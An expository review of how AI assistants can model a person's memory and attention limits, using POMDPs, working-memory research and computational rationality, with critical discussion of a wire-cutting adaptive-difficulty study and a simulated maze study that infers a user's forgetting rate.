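# Modelling the limits of human memory and attention for AI assistance

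## How a person's limits enter a model of their choices

A user model is an assistant's formal description of how a person forms beliefs and chooses actions. Tutoring programs, driver-assistance systems and chat assistants all use some form of user model, though often a crude one. Useful help depends on what the person currently knows, remembers and notices, which an assistant cannot observe directly and has to guess from behaviour. Researchers in human–computer interaction and cognitive science have therefore tried to include the limits of memory and attention in the user model as quantities that a system can estimate for a particular person and use to decide how to help.

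*More Than Irrational* (Zhu, Katt and Kaski, 2025) uses a misplaced phone as its everyday example of someone who searches in odd places because a memory has faded. The example, given here with invented numbers, shows most of how such a model works. The phone is in the kitchen, three minutes away. The bedroom is one minute away, and each room takes the same time to reach whether it is searched first or second. An owner who remembers seeing the phone in the kitchen, and gives a probability of 0.9 to its being there, should start in the kitchen, because the expected search time is 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 3.1 minutes, compared with 1 + 0.9 × 3 = 3.7 minutes starting in the bedroom. An owner who has forgotten, and gives each room a probability of 0.5, should start in the bedroom, because the expected time is 2.5 minutes, compared with 3.5 starting in the kitchen. The bedroom becomes the better place to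 start when the probability given to the kitchen falls below 0.75. Starting there may look foolish to an onlooker who knows where the phone is, but it is the best plan given what the owner remembers.

The probabilities that the owner puts on the two rooms form the owner's belief, which is a probability distribution over the possible states of the world. The belief is part of the owner's cognitive state, which is what is in the person's mind at this moment, and it can change with every glance or lapse. The rate at which the memory fades is a cognitive bound, a limit on mental processing that changes slowly or not at all. If the owner has a 20 per cent chance each hour of losing the memory, it survives three hours with probability 0.8³, or about a half. An assistant that knew this rate could calculate, before the owner had taken a step, how likely the owner was to need a reminder.

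People do not always take the option that looks best to them, so user models usually add some randomness. The common rule is softmax choice, under which better-valued actions are more probable but never certain. Write $b$ for the belief, $a$ for an action and $Q(b,a)$ for how good the action looks given the belief, which here is minus the expected number of minutes. Then the probability of choosing $a$ is

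$$\pi(a \mid b) = \frac{\exp(\tau\, Q(b,a))}{\sum_{a'} \exp(\tau\, Q(b,a'))}$$

The parameter τ sets how noisy the choice is. When τ is zero, the owner is equally likely to choose either option, and when τ is large, the owner chooses the better one nearly every time. With τ at 2, the owner who has forgotten starts in the bedroom 88 per cent of the time, compared with 23 per cent for the owner who remembers.

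An assistant whose user model leaves out forgetting assumes a belief of 0.9, so when it sees the owner walk to the bedroom, it can adjust only τ. Lowering τ makes the bedroom trip less surprising but never raises its probability above a half, because noise cannot make the worse option the more likely choice. The model therefore does not fit an owner who heads for the bedroom evening after evening. The two explanations also make different predictions if the rooms are swapped so that the kitchen is one minute away. The forgetful owner then starts in the kitchen and appears to remember, while the coin-toss model still predicts that half the trips will be wrong. They call for different help, too. A reminder raises a forgetful owner's belief from 0.5 to 0.9, which changes the choice, but it does not help an owner who already remembers and chooses erratically.

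A modeller may still have reason to leave the cause out. *Modelling bounded rational decision-making through Wasserstein constraints* (2025) treats every limit as a general cost of processing information, which works with existing optimisation algorithms and requires no theory of why people err. The modeller could also name the wrong cause. The owner may have gone to the bedroom for a jumper, for example, and Armstrong and Mindermann proved in 2018 that behaviour alone is not enough to determine both a person's goals and their limits. Modelling the cause is worthwhile when the assistant must predict behaviour in new situations, or when the cause determines which help will work. Even then, the model keeps the noise to account for whatever the modeller has left out.

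### The search as a decision process

A real search takes more than one step, and the searcher learns something at each one. The standard model for this is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which an agent makes a sequence of choices based on its belief about the state of the world, which it cannot fully see. A POMDP has seven parts, $(S, A, T, R, O, \Omega, \gamma)$. In the phone example, $S$ is the set of possible states (where the phone is and where the owner is), and $A$ is the set of actions (going to one room or the other). $T$ gives the probability of each next state after an action, and $R$ gives the reward, which here is minus the minutes spent. $\Omega$ is the set of the owner's possible observations, and $O$ gives the probability of each observation in each state. The discount factor $\gamma$ makes later rewards count for less.

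After taking an action $a$ and observing $o$, the agent revises its old belief $b$ into a new one, $b'$, by Bayes' rule:

$$b'(s') \propto O(o \mid s') \sum_{s} T(s' \mid s, a)\, b(s)$$

Here $s$ is the state before the action and $s'$ the state after it. Read from right to left, the formula carries the old belief forward through whatever may have changed in the meantime, weights each state by how probable the latest observation would be in that state, and rescales the results so that the probabilities add up to one. For example, the owner might start with a belief of 0.5 that the phone is on the kitchen counter, then glimpse something phone-shaped there. If that sight is nine times as probable when the phone is there as when it isn't, the belief rises to 0.9.

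The model so far assumes perfect memory. Zhu and colleagues add a memory process between what the person has observed and what the person believes. Each past observation has an internal copy, which can fade or change later. A one-step update no longer works, because it assumes that the old belief already contains all the relevant information from past observations. The modelled person instead recomputes the belief from the whole remembered history, including any errors, and then applies softmax choice to the result. If the glimpse is missing from that history, the calculation is still correct, but it gives 0.5 instead of 0.9. An assistant can't see the forgetting rate and has to infer it from the trips it observes.

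The transition term $T$ can make an owner with a flawless memory look forgetful. If a housemate kept moving things, this owner's belief would also drift towards 0.5 as the hours pass, and the owner would make the same trips as a forgetful owner who lives alone. An assistant can tell the two owners apart only if it has correct information about the housemate.

### What psychology supplies

Remembering where you left a phone hours ago takes long-term memory, but much of the help that an assistant might give during a task depends on working memory, the small, short-lived store that holds information in use. *The multicomponent model of working memory fifty years on* (Hitch, Allen and Baddeley, 2024) reviews the experiments with which Baddeley and Hitch began their work on the model in 1974. People reasoned, read prose or learned lists while holding irrelevant material in mind. A light load did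 little or no harm, and a load that filled short-term memory did moderate harm. Performance would be expected to collapse under the heavier load if the tasks relied on short-term memory alone, so Baddeley and Hitch concluded that short-term memory was only one part of the working memory system.

Their model now has four components. The phonological loop holds speech-like material, which people refresh by repeating it silently. The visuospatial sketchpad holds images and locations. The central executive directs attention but stores nothing. The episodic buffer, added later, combines material from the other stores and from long-term memory into whole episodes. In one experiment, keeping a stylus on a moving spot of light disrupted a memory task that relied on spatial imagery but did not disrupt a verbal one. If that carries over to ordinary tasks, a single number can't describe cognitive load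 (the demand a task makes on working memory at a given time), and whether a spoken hint adds less load than a map depends on what the person is already doing.

How much short-term memory holds depends on what you count. In 1956 George Miller put the figure at about seven items, which Cowan (2001), in *The magical number 4 in short-term memory*, describes as a rough estimate and a rhetorical device. Cowan's own figure is about four chunks, where a chunk is a group that the person treats as one thing. Gilchrist (2015), in *How should we measure chunks?*, gives the example of AWOLNASAMIA, a string of eleven letters that becomes three chunks for anyone who spots AWOL, NASA and MIA. People who can rehearse and regroup items will therefore seem to have more capacity than they do, so Cowan bases his figure on conditions that prevent rehearsal and regrouping.

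The usual test flashes an array of coloured squares, shows it again, and asks whether one particular square has changed colour. If a person holds $k$ of $N$ squares and guesses about the rest, then

$$k = N(H + C - 1)$$

where $H$ is the share of real changes the person detects and $C$ the share of unchanged squares the person recognises as unchanged. Eight squares with 75 per cent on both counts gives a capacity of four. Morra, Patella and Muscella (2024), in *Modelling Working Memory Capacity*, ran the test with a refined version of this calculation that also allows for lapses of attention and lopsided guessing. Twenty-four adolescents had an average capacity of 4.39 when they saw the array for 120 milliseconds, and 7.01 when they saw it for five seconds. Morra and colleagues do not accept the higher figure as a capacity, because a long look lets people group and recode. Their estimate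 of lapses is just as useful to a designer: on the brief displays the participants attended about 94 per cent of the time, so some of their errors came from not looking, which no amount of spare capacity would have prevented.

Time explains only part of the gap between four and seven. On a second task, in which people press a learned key for every feature they spot in a figure, the same adolescents averaged 5.29, about one unit more than on the brief squares. Morra and colleagues suggest that the procedure of the squares task itself takes up one unit, which Cowan's way of counting leaves out. The measured limit also depends on rehearsal and scoring. *Colors, characters, locations, and shapes* recounts experiments by Chen and Cowan in which people who could not rehearse recalled about three chunks, whatever the length of the list or the size of the chunks. When people could rehearse and had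 to give the words in strict order, the limit appeared to be a number of words instead. Researchers also disagree about whether capacity is a number of items at all. *Adaptive chunking improves effective working memory capacity* contrasts the "slots" view, on which a few items are stored and the rest are lost, with the "resource" view, on which every item is stored but each addition makes the others less precise. A designer who hard-codes four or seven is relying on a result from a different task. It is safer to treat capacity as an unknown and estimate it for the particular person and job.

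Psychologists also disagree about why people lose items from working memory. On the decay account, which *Computational Constraints in Cognitive Theories of Forgetting* treats as the standard one, a trace weakens with time unless the person refreshes it. On the interference account, forgetting comes from what the person does in the meantime, not from the passage of time itself. *A Computational Model of Working Memory Integrating Time-Based Decay and Interference* points out that supporters of decay accept interference as well, so the dispute is over whether decay exists. Baddeley and Hitch initially supported decay. People recalled fewer words when the words took longer to say, which suggested that traces last about two seconds without rehearsal. Later studies cast doubt on that, and papers on the two sides have since gone back and forth in what *Similarity-Based Compression in Working Memory*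 calls a "ping-pong game". Hitch and colleagues now expect no answer until someone finds better methods. Meanwhile, an assistant has to time its reminders without that answer. If its user model contains a forgetting rate per minute, it will time them by the clock. If interference is the real cause of forgetting, it will then send needless reminders to a person who sat quietly and remind one who has just dealt with three emails too late.

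These models treat attention as selection, which means processing some information at the expense of the rest. Hitch and colleagues describe experiments in which people watched a series of coloured shapes, knowing that the first would earn a bigger reward than the others. They remembered the first shape better and the others worse, but the total remembered stayed the same. In related experiments, an irrelevant shape shown after the series impaired memory more when it resembled the shapes people were trying to remember. These results are a concern for alert design, because pointing to one fact draws attention away from the facts around it, and an alert that looks like the material the user is holding in mind may be the most damaging kind. But the experiments used coloured shapes over a few seconds, and Hitch and colleagues themselves call generalisation "an obvious issue".

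### Optimal under which limits?

To predict what a person will do, a model must connect capacities and forgetting rates to choices. In this literature the connection is usually computational rationality, the hypothesis that people choose as well as their cognitive bounds, information and goals allow. The forgetful owner who tries the bedroom first is computationally rational. *Must AI Spell It Out?* (2026), a study of how people understand alerts under time pressure, credits such models with predicting behaviour from typing to driving, but notes that they describe a user acting alone, whereas assistance involves two parties.

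Resource rationality is a near-synonym that emphasises the time and effort thinking takes, and is associated mainly with *Resource-rational analysis* (Lieder and Griffiths, 2020). *Toward a normative theory of (self-)management by goal-setting* (2023) scores each mental strategy by the expected utility of its result minus an expected penalty for the time and effort it takes. The resource-rational strategy is the best-scoring one that the person's brain can run. In the phone example, suppose the forgetful owner could stop and retrace the evening, and would end up 90 per cent sure of one room or the other. The search would then take 3.1 minutes on average if that room is the kitchen and 1.3 if it is the bedroom. The mean is 2.2 minutes, against 2.5 for setting off straight away. Retracing the evening is therefore worth at most 18 seconds of thought, and a person who doesn't bother may be making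 no mistake.

Models that include a person's limits appeal to engineers because the predictions carry over to new situations. *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models* (2021), a review written for robotics, argues that once the limits are in the model, engineers can find the best strategy for a new situation by solving a new decision problem, without first collecting data there. Collins, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024), in *Building Machines that Learn and Think with People*, want AI systems to represent a person's "(possibly false) beliefs, and resource limitations" for much the same reason.

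The main objection to computational rationality is that no behaviour could count against it. Whatever a person does, a modeller can probably find some limit under which it would have been optimal. *Surprisal Theory is Tautological (without Rational Grounding)* (2026) makes the same point about surprisal theory, which holds that a word is harder to process the less the reader expects it. If the theory's defenders attribute every poor prediction to bounded rationality without specifying the bounds, they can explain any departure after the fact, and they add a free parameter to the theory without adding content. Computational rationality is especially open to this objection because it makes a strong claim, that people use their limited time and memory almost as well as possible. Fleig-Goldstein (2026), in *Closing the Loop in Cognitive Science*, contrasts this with the view of Herbert Simon,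 who introduced bounded rationality in the 1950s. Simon held that people reason until they run out of time or memory and then stop, with no guarantee that they used either well.

One reply is to set the limits on independent grounds. *Surprisal Theory is Tautological* asks for this and gives known memory limitations as an example. Fleig-Goldstein's reply is that a gap between optimal and actual behaviour can point to a hidden cognitive limit, provided that adding the limit improves predictions beyond the gap that suggested it. The comparison is with astronomy. When Uranus strayed from its calculated orbit, astronomers attributed the discrepancy to an unseen planet, which was later found.

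That is a fair standard, but Fleig-Goldstein's own main example, which is about how people sort objects into categories, has yet to meet it. The ideal method keeps track of every possible grouping, which nobody could do. A simplified method that carries forward a single grouping, drawn at random in proportion to its probability, matches human performance best. Yet in simulations by Thomas Icard, a method that carried ten groupings did better than one. To explain why people would still use only one, Icard tentatively suggests that a second grouping isn't worth having if the effort of keeping it outweighs 1 or 2 per cent of the difference in value between a right and a wrong prediction. But that figure is derived from the discrepancy it is meant to explain, and Fleig-Goldstein leaves testing it on other behaviour to future research.

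The objection therefore holds against any single fit of a bound to behaviour, but not once the same bound must also predict behaviour in another situation. In the phone example, one could measure the owner's rate of forgetting with an unrelated memory test and use it to predict the trips, or estimate the rate in one house and predict what happens when the rooms are rearranged. Either prediction would be a useful test of the bound because it could turn out to be wrong.

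### How much psychology the user model contains

Some assistants use the findings above only as rules of thumb, while others simulate the user's memory. Liefooghe and van Maanen (2023), in *Three levels at which the user's cognition can be represented*, distinguish these levels using software for learning facts as the running example.

At the anecdotal level, psychology only inspires the design. Flashcard programs, for example, bring back the cards a learner gets wrong and spread practice over time, because repetition and spacing are known to help. But they have no model of the learner's mind, so they cannot tell whether a learner who answers wrongly has forgotten the word or is tired.

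A user model at the computational level represents what a learner's mind achieves, but not how. For example, programs based on item-response theory estimate each learner's ability and each fact's difficulty, and use both to compute the probability of a correct answer. After every answer, they revise both estimates and use them to choose the next fact.

The algorithmic level adds the mental process. Liefooghe and van Maanen's example is RuggedLearning, a program based on the ACT-R theory of memory. Each encounter with a fact leaves a trace that is strongest immediately afterwards and then decays at a rate that depends on the learner and the fact. The traces add up to an activation, which determines the chance of recall. The program quizzes the learner on whichever fact's activation is about to fall below a threshold. It also predicts how long the answer will take and corrects its parameters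 when the prediction is off, so a slow correct answer provides information that a flashcard program would miss. The program repeats facts sooner for a learner with a high forgetting rate, and it can give that rate as its reason.

In the phone example, the anecdotal assistant displays the phone's last known location after an hour because people forget things. The computational assistant estimates the probability that this owner still remembers where it is. The algorithmic assistant models how the owner's memory has changed since they last saw the phone. Zhu and colleagues build this kind of user model.

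Liefooghe and van Maanen favour the deeper levels because they give better assurance that an inference from behaviour to mind is correct. They concede that a model tied closely to a theory of mental processing will include that theory's mistakes, and that the theory may be wrong or incomplete. Because decay itself is disputed, any assistant that uses a forgetting curve runs this risk. Sense and colleagues, who worked on the same family of programs, reported in 2016 that a person's rate of forgetting is stable over time but differs across materials, so even a rate measured well on French vocabulary may be of little use for phones.

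## Estimating how many items a person can hold: a wire-cutting task

Of the bounds described so far, capacity is the easiest to build into an assistant, because it is a single whole number and every success or failure at a memory task provides evidence about it. Van Sinttruije, Oliehoek and Oertel (2026), in *Balancing the Mental Load*, tested such an assistant on 120 people. Their task borrows from *Keep Talking and Nobody Explodes*, a video game about defusing bombs. An AI agent gives the participant a sequence of wires to remember. The participant then solves a puzzle by cutting the right wires, and afterwards recalls the sequence. The agent's only decision, which it makes 12 times in about half an hour, is how many wires to include. If it includes too many, the participant loses track, and if it includes too few, an operator in a real emergency would lack information.

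### A user model with one hidden number

The POMDP here describes the agent's choices, whereas in the phone example it described the owner's. The agent cannot observe the participant's capacity, so it holds a belief over the eight values from 3 to 10. The lower limit comes from an existing memory test and the upper one from the best performance in a pilot with 31 people. The range includes both Cowan's estimate of four and Miller's of seven. The agent can assign any number of wires from 3 to 10, and afterwards it observes only whether the participant's recall was correct. This observation has a fixed 10 per cent chance of being misleading. The user model does not represent how people memorise things or choose what to do.

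The agent starts with a uniform belief, which gives each capacity a probability of 1/8. Five of the eight values are six or more, so the probability that the participant can hold at least six wires starts at 0.625. Suppose the agent assigns six wires and the participant recalls them. If the 10 per cent error applies in both directions, a person who can hold six succeeds 90 per cent of the time, and a person who can't still succeeds 10 per cent of the time. Leaving aside any change in capacity between trials, Bayes' rule gives

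$$P(\text{capacity} \ge 6 \mid \text{correct}) = \frac{0.9 \times 0.625}{0.9 \times 0.625 + 0.1 \times 0.375} \approx 0.94$$

After a failure, the same calculation with 0.9 and 0.1 swapped gives about 0.16. A single answer therefore moves the belief a long way.

The symmetric error makes lucky guesses too likely, since it implies that someone who can hold three wires would recall ten of them one time in ten. *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which describes a POMDP for tutoring, also uses a figure of 10 per cent, but only for slips, when a student who has the knowledge answers wrongly. If the wire-cutting error worked that way, a success with six wires would prove a capacity of at least six, and a failure would lower the probability of that capacity to 0.14. The model also gives the same chance of success with one wire too many as with seven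 too many, although real recall gets worse gradually as lists get longer.

### Why the rewards favour short lists

The agent's reward is +100 when the number of wires matches the participant's capacity, −50 when it is too high and −10 when it is too low. Nobody knows the true capacity, so the agent cannot observe these rewards during the task. It uses them only to compare its options in advance.

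Under the uniform belief, three wires have an expected reward of 100/8 − 10 × 7/8 = 3.75. Each extra wire lowers the expected reward by 5, to −11.25 for six wires and −31.25 for ten. An extra wire changes the reward in only two cases. If the participant could hold exactly the shorter list, the extra wire turns a match into an overload and the agent loses 150. If the participant could hold exactly the longer list, the agent gains 110. On immediate reward alone, an extra wire is therefore worthwhile only when the higher capacity is at least 1.36 times as probable as the lower one.

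Everyone in the model can hold three wires, so the agent learns nothing about a participant's capacity from a success or failure with a list of three. An agent that plans ahead therefore has a reason to try more. With two trials to go and no drift in capacity, the best first list has four wires, with an expected total of 12.3 after discounting, compared with 7.3 for three. Most of the gain comes from the failures, because a participant who fails with four wires can probably hold only three, and the agent can then collect the reward for a match. With 12 trials to go, the agent has longer to use what it learns, so an even harder first list can be worthwhile. The penalties make the agent cautious but don't guarantee an easy start, and the study's results suggest that participants did not get one.

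### Capacity that drifts

The model also lets capacity change during the session. In trials 1 to 5, the transition probabilities favour higher capacities, on the assumption that practice makes the task more routine. They favour lower capacities at trial 6, to represent a source of stress, and again in trials 9 to 12, to represent fatigue. Suppose, to use an invented figure, that the stress lowers a participant's capacity by one wire with a probability of 0.3. An agent that was 94 per cent sure of a capacity of at least six, after the success in the example above, would then be only 88 per cent sure, even though it had not seen a failure.

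This schedule is the same for everyone. The agent infers stress and fatigue from the trial number instead of measuring them, so a participant who thrives under pressure can correct the agent only by succeeding. How well the schedule fits people in general is also uncertain, and the evidence differs for practice, stress and fatigue.

Whether practice changes capacity depends on what "capacity" means. *A Dual-SOM Learner Model of Instructional Efficiency within Cognitive Load Theory* (2026) distinguishes absolute capacity, which stays constant, from effective capacity, which shrinks when the material is complex or unfamiliar. If that is right, the number that drifts in the wire-cutting model is effective capacity, which is closer to a cognitive state than to a bound. Practice on the memory test itself seems to improve scores little. Woods, Wyma and colleagues (2016), in *The Effects of Repeat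 Testing, Malingering, and Traumatic Brain Injury*, tested 49 people's memory for sequences of locations in three weekly sessions. The average span rose from 5.95 to 6.09, but the improvement was not significant. Every display was new, though, so participants had little to learn. The wire-cutting task also included a puzzle, and people may have had more memory to spare once they knew how to solve it.

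The treatment of stress is more doubtful. Hunter and Shields (2024), in *Writing about a stressful experience can impair visual working memory*, asked 282 people to write for six minutes about either an unresolved source of stress or the previous day, and then gave them the coloured-squares test. They fitted a model that separates attention from capacity. Attention to the task was lower in the stressed group (0.866 compared with 0.897), but capacity did not differ significantly. The scores on arrays of different sizes fit that result, because attention can lapse on a small array as easily as on a large one. The groups differed most clearly on arrays of two squares, which almost anyone can hold, whereas a loss of capacity would affect only arrays too large to hold. The differences at five and eight squares fell just short of significance.

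Stress may have affected the wire-cutters differently, because they were working against a clock rather than writing about a bad memory. The agent cannot detect such a difference, because it assumes a fixed error rate of 10 per cent. If stress makes people's minds wander more often, the extra mistakes lower the agent's estimate of their capacity, and it shortens the list.

Bach, Brandstetter and colleagues found in *A Comparison of Experimental Methods to Induce Mental Fatigue* that 16 minutes of a demanding task, adjusted to each individual, was enough to make people feel mentally tired and slow their reactions. Half an hour of wire-cutting could plausibly tire people too. But slower reactions don't imply that people can hold fewer items, and the size of the decline in the model remains an assumption.

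### What happened with 120 people

Van Sinttruije and colleagues recruited participants aged 18 to 50 through Prolific, an online platform for research studies. Forty worked with an agent whose model came from the literature, 40 with a version fitted to data, and 40 with a simple baseline that added a wire after each success and removed one after two failures in a row. The first six trials had neutral feedback. Before the last six, participants were told that they had a partner and that each could win $3 if both worked faster without losing accuracy. A red timer ran during each of these trials, and mistakes brought up "WRONG" in red.

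Participants recalled significantly more sequences correctly with either model-based agent than with the baseline. The advantage came from the later trials. In a logistic regression, which models the log-odds of a correct answer as a straight line over the trials $t$, the published coefficients give

$$\text{baseline: } 1.26 - 0.16t \qquad \text{literature: } -0.54 + 0.18t \qquad \text{fitted: } 0.23 + 0.05t$$

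Both model-based agents start below the baseline and overtake it at about trial five. The table gives these results as percentages for the first and last trials, along with the participants' ratings of difficulty.

| | Baseline | Model from the literature | Model fitted to data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct at trial 1, by the regression | 75% | 41% | 57% |
| Correct at trial 12, by the regression | 34% | 83% | 70% |
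| Trials rated difficult, of 480 | 319 | 282 | 308 |
| Trials rated moderate | 133 | 185 | 152 |
| Trials rated easy | 28 | 13 | 20 |

The model-based agents probably started poorly because they were still learning about the participant. If the baseline began with three wires, like the memory test it came from, the model-based agents must have started with longer lists to do so much worse. By the end, the group whose agent used the model from the literature was getting most sequences right. The fitted agent's line is almost flat, so its advantage at the end comes more from the baseline's decline than from its own improvement.

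Van Sinttruije and colleagues take the ratings as a sign that the agent using the model from the literature matched the difficulty to the person better. Its participants rated significantly more trials moderate than the baseline's participants did, but they still rated 59 per cent of trials difficult, compared with 66 per cent for the baseline. The significance test also treats the 1,440 ratings as independent, although 120 people gave 12 each, so it probably overstates the evidence for a difference. The fitted agent's ratings did not differ significantly from either other group's.

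Participants rated their stress from 0 to 10 after each block of six trials, and the ratings rose under pressure. The three groups did not differ overall, but the effect of the pressure depended on the agent (interaction p < .001), and participants whose agent used the model from the literature appeared less affected. Van Sinttruije and colleagues suggest that the agent's adjustments reduced the stress. But according to the regression, baseline participants got more than half of the later trials wrong, and they saw a red "WRONG" after each mistake. They may have been more stressed just because they failed more often. If so, any rule that gave them shorter lists late in the session would also have calmed them.

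### A baseline that makes people fail

Psychologists call a rule like the baseline's an adaptive staircase. Van Sinttruije and colleagues took theirs from *Improving digit span assessment of short-term verbal memory* (2011), which used it to measure how many digits people can repeat. Levitt (1971), in *Transformed Up-Down Methods in Psychoacoustics*, worked out where such rules settle. A staircase stops climbing when its next move is as likely to be down as up. The baseline moves down only after two failures in a row, so if $p$ is the chance of a correct answer, the balance comes where

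$$(1 - p)^2 = 0.5, \quad \text{so} \quad p \approx 0.293$$

If it runs long enough, the baseline keeps people at a level where they succeed about 30 per cent of the time. The regression estimates a similar success rate, 34 per cent, for the baseline's last trial.

This does no harm in a test. Woods and colleagues used the same rule because it presents sequences both above and below a person's span, and they used these to estimate the length the person would get right half the time. An assistant has a different purpose, and Levitt's paper also covers the mirror-image rule, which makes the task harder after two successes and easier after one failure, and settles at 70.7 per cent correct. That rule would have been much harder for the model-based agents to beat, and it needs no theory of memory. Like any staircase, it also follows gradual changes in ability, whatever the cause.

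The model-based agents might still have outperformed the mirror-image rule. Starting from three wires, that rule needs six straight successes to reach six wires, which takes half the session, while an agent with a belief over capacities can move to six immediately. But the study did not test this, and shows only that a model of capacity gives better results than a rule that overloads people by design.

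Van Sinttruije and colleagues argue that their agents did not win by setting easier tasks, because the mean number of wires did not differ significantly between the groups. This does not prove that the difficulty was equal, since a study with 40 people in each group could have missed a real difference, and even a fraction of a wire matters when people are close to their limit. To support the claim, they would need to decide what difference is too small to matter and show that the data rule out anything larger.

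Equal means would not settle the question either. Someone who always recalls six wires but never seven would receive 3, 4, 5 and 6 wires from the baseline, then 7 twice, then 6 again, and so on. Over 12 trials the mean is exactly six wires, and the person gets six trials right. If an agent assigned six wires every time, the mean would be the same, but the person would get all 12 right. In one sense this supports the model-based approach, because a good assistant should put the same number of wires in the right places. But it also makes the average number of wires a poor measure of how hard the task was.

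### Fitting the model to data

The model from the literature relied on the researchers' judgement about how quickly capacity changes. They estimated the fitted version's parameters from the responses of the 80 participants in the other two groups, using particle marginal Metropolis–Hastings, a method from Andrieu, Doucet and Holenstein's *Particle Markov chain Monte Carlo methods* (2010). Judging a set of parameter values requires the probability of the observed responses under those values. The method deals with a common difficulty in calculating this probability, which is that it depends on capacities nobody saw. With eight possible capacities and 12 trials, one participant's capacity could have followed about 69 billion paths.

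A particle filter estimates the probability from a sample of paths. It might start with 1,000 simulated participants, called "particles", whose capacities are spread evenly from 3 to 10. If the real participant recalled six wires, the 625 particles that can hold six get a weight of 0.9, and the other 375 get a weight of 0.1. The average weight, 0.6, is the estimated probability of that success. The filter then draws 1,000 new particles from these in proportion to their weights, changes their capacities according to the drift under test, and moves on to the next trial. The product of the average weights from all the trials, $\hat{L}(\theta)$, estimates the probability of the whole series of responses under the parameter values $\theta$.

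The Metropolis–Hastings part searches through the parameter values. From the current values $\theta$ it proposes a small random change to $\theta'$, and accepts the change with probability

$$\min\left(1, \frac{p(\theta')\,\hat{L}(\theta')}{p(\theta)\,\hat{L}(\theta)}\right)$$

where $p$ is the prior, which expresses how plausible the values were before the data came in. (This version of the formula assumes that a step and its reverse are equally likely proposals.) Repeated many times, the procedure visits parameter values in proportion to their posterior probability. As *Particle Filters and Data Assimilation* (2017) explains, it is the standard rule with an estimate in place of the true probability. *MCMC for State Space models* (2025) notes that the filter's estimate is unbiased, meaning that it is right on average, and for that reason the noise in it does not distort the final answer.

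The particle filter isn't strictly necessary for a model this small. With eight possible capacities, an ordinary belief update also gives the exact probability of each response. For example, the 0.6 above is the denominator in the first calculation of this section. An exact calculation would at least have ruled out filter noise as a reason for a poor fit.

Van Sinttruije and colleagues predicted that the fitted agent would do better than the one based on the literature, but the two did not differ significantly in accuracy. They suggest that the original model may already have been broad enough to cover the variation between people, or that the fit may have been poor or too closely tailored to the earlier participants. The prior may also have limited any improvement by keeping the two agents similar, since they centred it on the values from the literature and chose its width to favour estimates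 within 20 per cent of them.

The result provides no evidence on whether fitting a model to an individual helps. The data that Van Sinttruije and colleagues call "user-specific" came from 80 other people, whose pooled responses they used to estimate one set of parameters. They then gave the resulting agent to 40 new people. Both versions of the agent adapted to each person in the same way, by updating a belief about capacity after each trial, and neither learned how quickly that person improved or tired. By contrast, the tutoring system in *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* has separate parameters for each student on each module, including one for how quickly the student improves. The fitted group must also have taken part after the other two groups, whose data the fit needed, so any change in who was signing up on Prolific could have affected the comparison.

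Twelve right-or-wrong answers are too few to estimate one person's rates of learning and tiring. Partial credit would extract more information from each trial, because it would distinguish someone who recalls five wires out of six from someone who recalls none. *Generalized learning induced by training and tDCS* describes a digit-span test that uses the baseline's staircase but scores the fraction of digits recalled. Bringing people back would also help, because individuals' spans were consistent across the weekly sessions that Woods and colleagues ran, with an intraclass correlation of 0.84, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. If the same person returned, an agent could start from what it had learned the week before instead of from a uniform belief, and might avoid the poor opening trials.

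## Inferring how fast a user forgets: a simulated maze

The wire-cutting agent could measure memory directly because every trial ended with a recall test. An assistant that helps someone find a phone can't keep quizzing the person, so it has to estimate memory from what the person does. Zhu and colleagues (AAAI conference proceedings, March 2026) built a method for this and tested it on a simulated user with an unknown forgetting rate. The user walks through a small maze while an assistant watches, estimates the rate and decides whether to help. No human took part, so the results only show how well the method works when its model of the user is correct. Other researchers' experiments on how real people recheck things and judge their own memories suggest where that model would be wrong.

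### A maze in which looking is optional

The maze is shaped like a T. The user starts in the hallway, and a room at the bottom contains an object, such as a ball. Each end of the crossbar at the top corresponds to a different object, and the user succeeds by reaching the end that matches the object in the room. At each step it can move one square in any of four directions or stay where it is, and it sees only the three-by-three block of squares around it. Reaching the correct end earns

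$$1 - 0.9 \times \frac{\text{steps taken}}{\text{maximum steps}}$$

and anything else earns nothing.

The Farama Foundation's *Memory*, a standard grid-world test, has much the same layout, but its agent starts in the room with the object and sees it without having to make a trip. In the version that Zhu and colleagues use, each visit to the room takes time. A user's decisions about when to look, how long to look and whether to go back all depend on its memory, so the assistant can learn about that memory from them.

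### A memory that loses entries

The simulated user keeps a remembered history of what it has seen and done, written $\tilde h_t$ at step $t$. At each step, it adds the latest observation and action to this history, then a random memory process, $f_\theta$, alters the result. In the maze, with probability θ, $f_\theta$ replaces each remembered sighting of the object with a default value. The forgetting rate θ is the user's cognitive bound, and the remaining history is part of its cognitive state. The first chance of forgetting a sighting comes on the step when it occurs. A sighting survives three such chances with probability $(1-\theta)^3$, which is 0.512 when θ is 0.2 and 0.064 when θ is 0.6.

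The user then works out its belief about the maze from everything left in the history:

$$\tilde b_t(s_t) \propto \sum_{s_0,\dots,s_{t-1}} p(s_0)\,O(\tilde o_t^{\,0} \mid s_0)\prod_{i=1}^{t} O(\tilde o_t^{\,i} \mid s_i)\,T(s_i \mid s_{i-1}, \tilde a_t^{\,i-1})$$

Here $\tilde o_t^{\,i}$ is the user's memory, at step $t$, of its observation at step $i$. The formula weights every sequence of states that could have led to the present state by how well that sequence fits the remembered observations and actions.

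The ordinary one-step update fails when the user forgets an observation. Suppose the user sees that the object is a ball, becomes certain of it, and forgets the sighting two steps later. No later observation is evidence against a ball, so the update would leave the belief at 1 when it should return to 0.5. To correct it, the user would have to divide the lost sighting back out, but a belief is only a set of probabilities and doesn't record which observations produced them. The current belief isn't enough to predict the next one, either. With θ at 0.4, a user with one sighting in memory has a 60 per cent chance of still knowing the object after the next step, and a user with two has an 84 per cent chance, although both are equally certain now.

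The last part of the model is the policy, which picks actions by the softmax rule. Zhu and colleagues trained eleven policies by reinforcement learning (trial and error in the simulated maze), one for each value of θ from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. When the user forms a belief, it assumes that the history it remembers is correct. But its policy was trained at its own forgetting rate, so it acts as if it knows exactly how forgetful it is.

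### How behaviour changes with the forgetting rate

With perfect memory (θ = 0), the user steps down once, sees the object and goes straight to the correct end. At θ = 0.4 it collects several sightings before it leaves. At θ = 0.7 it forgets the object on the way, notices before it has to turn, and goes back down to check. With no memory (θ = 1), it skips the room and picks an end at random. Zhu and colleagues show one representative path for each rate, so we can't tell how regularly a user at that rate behaves this way.

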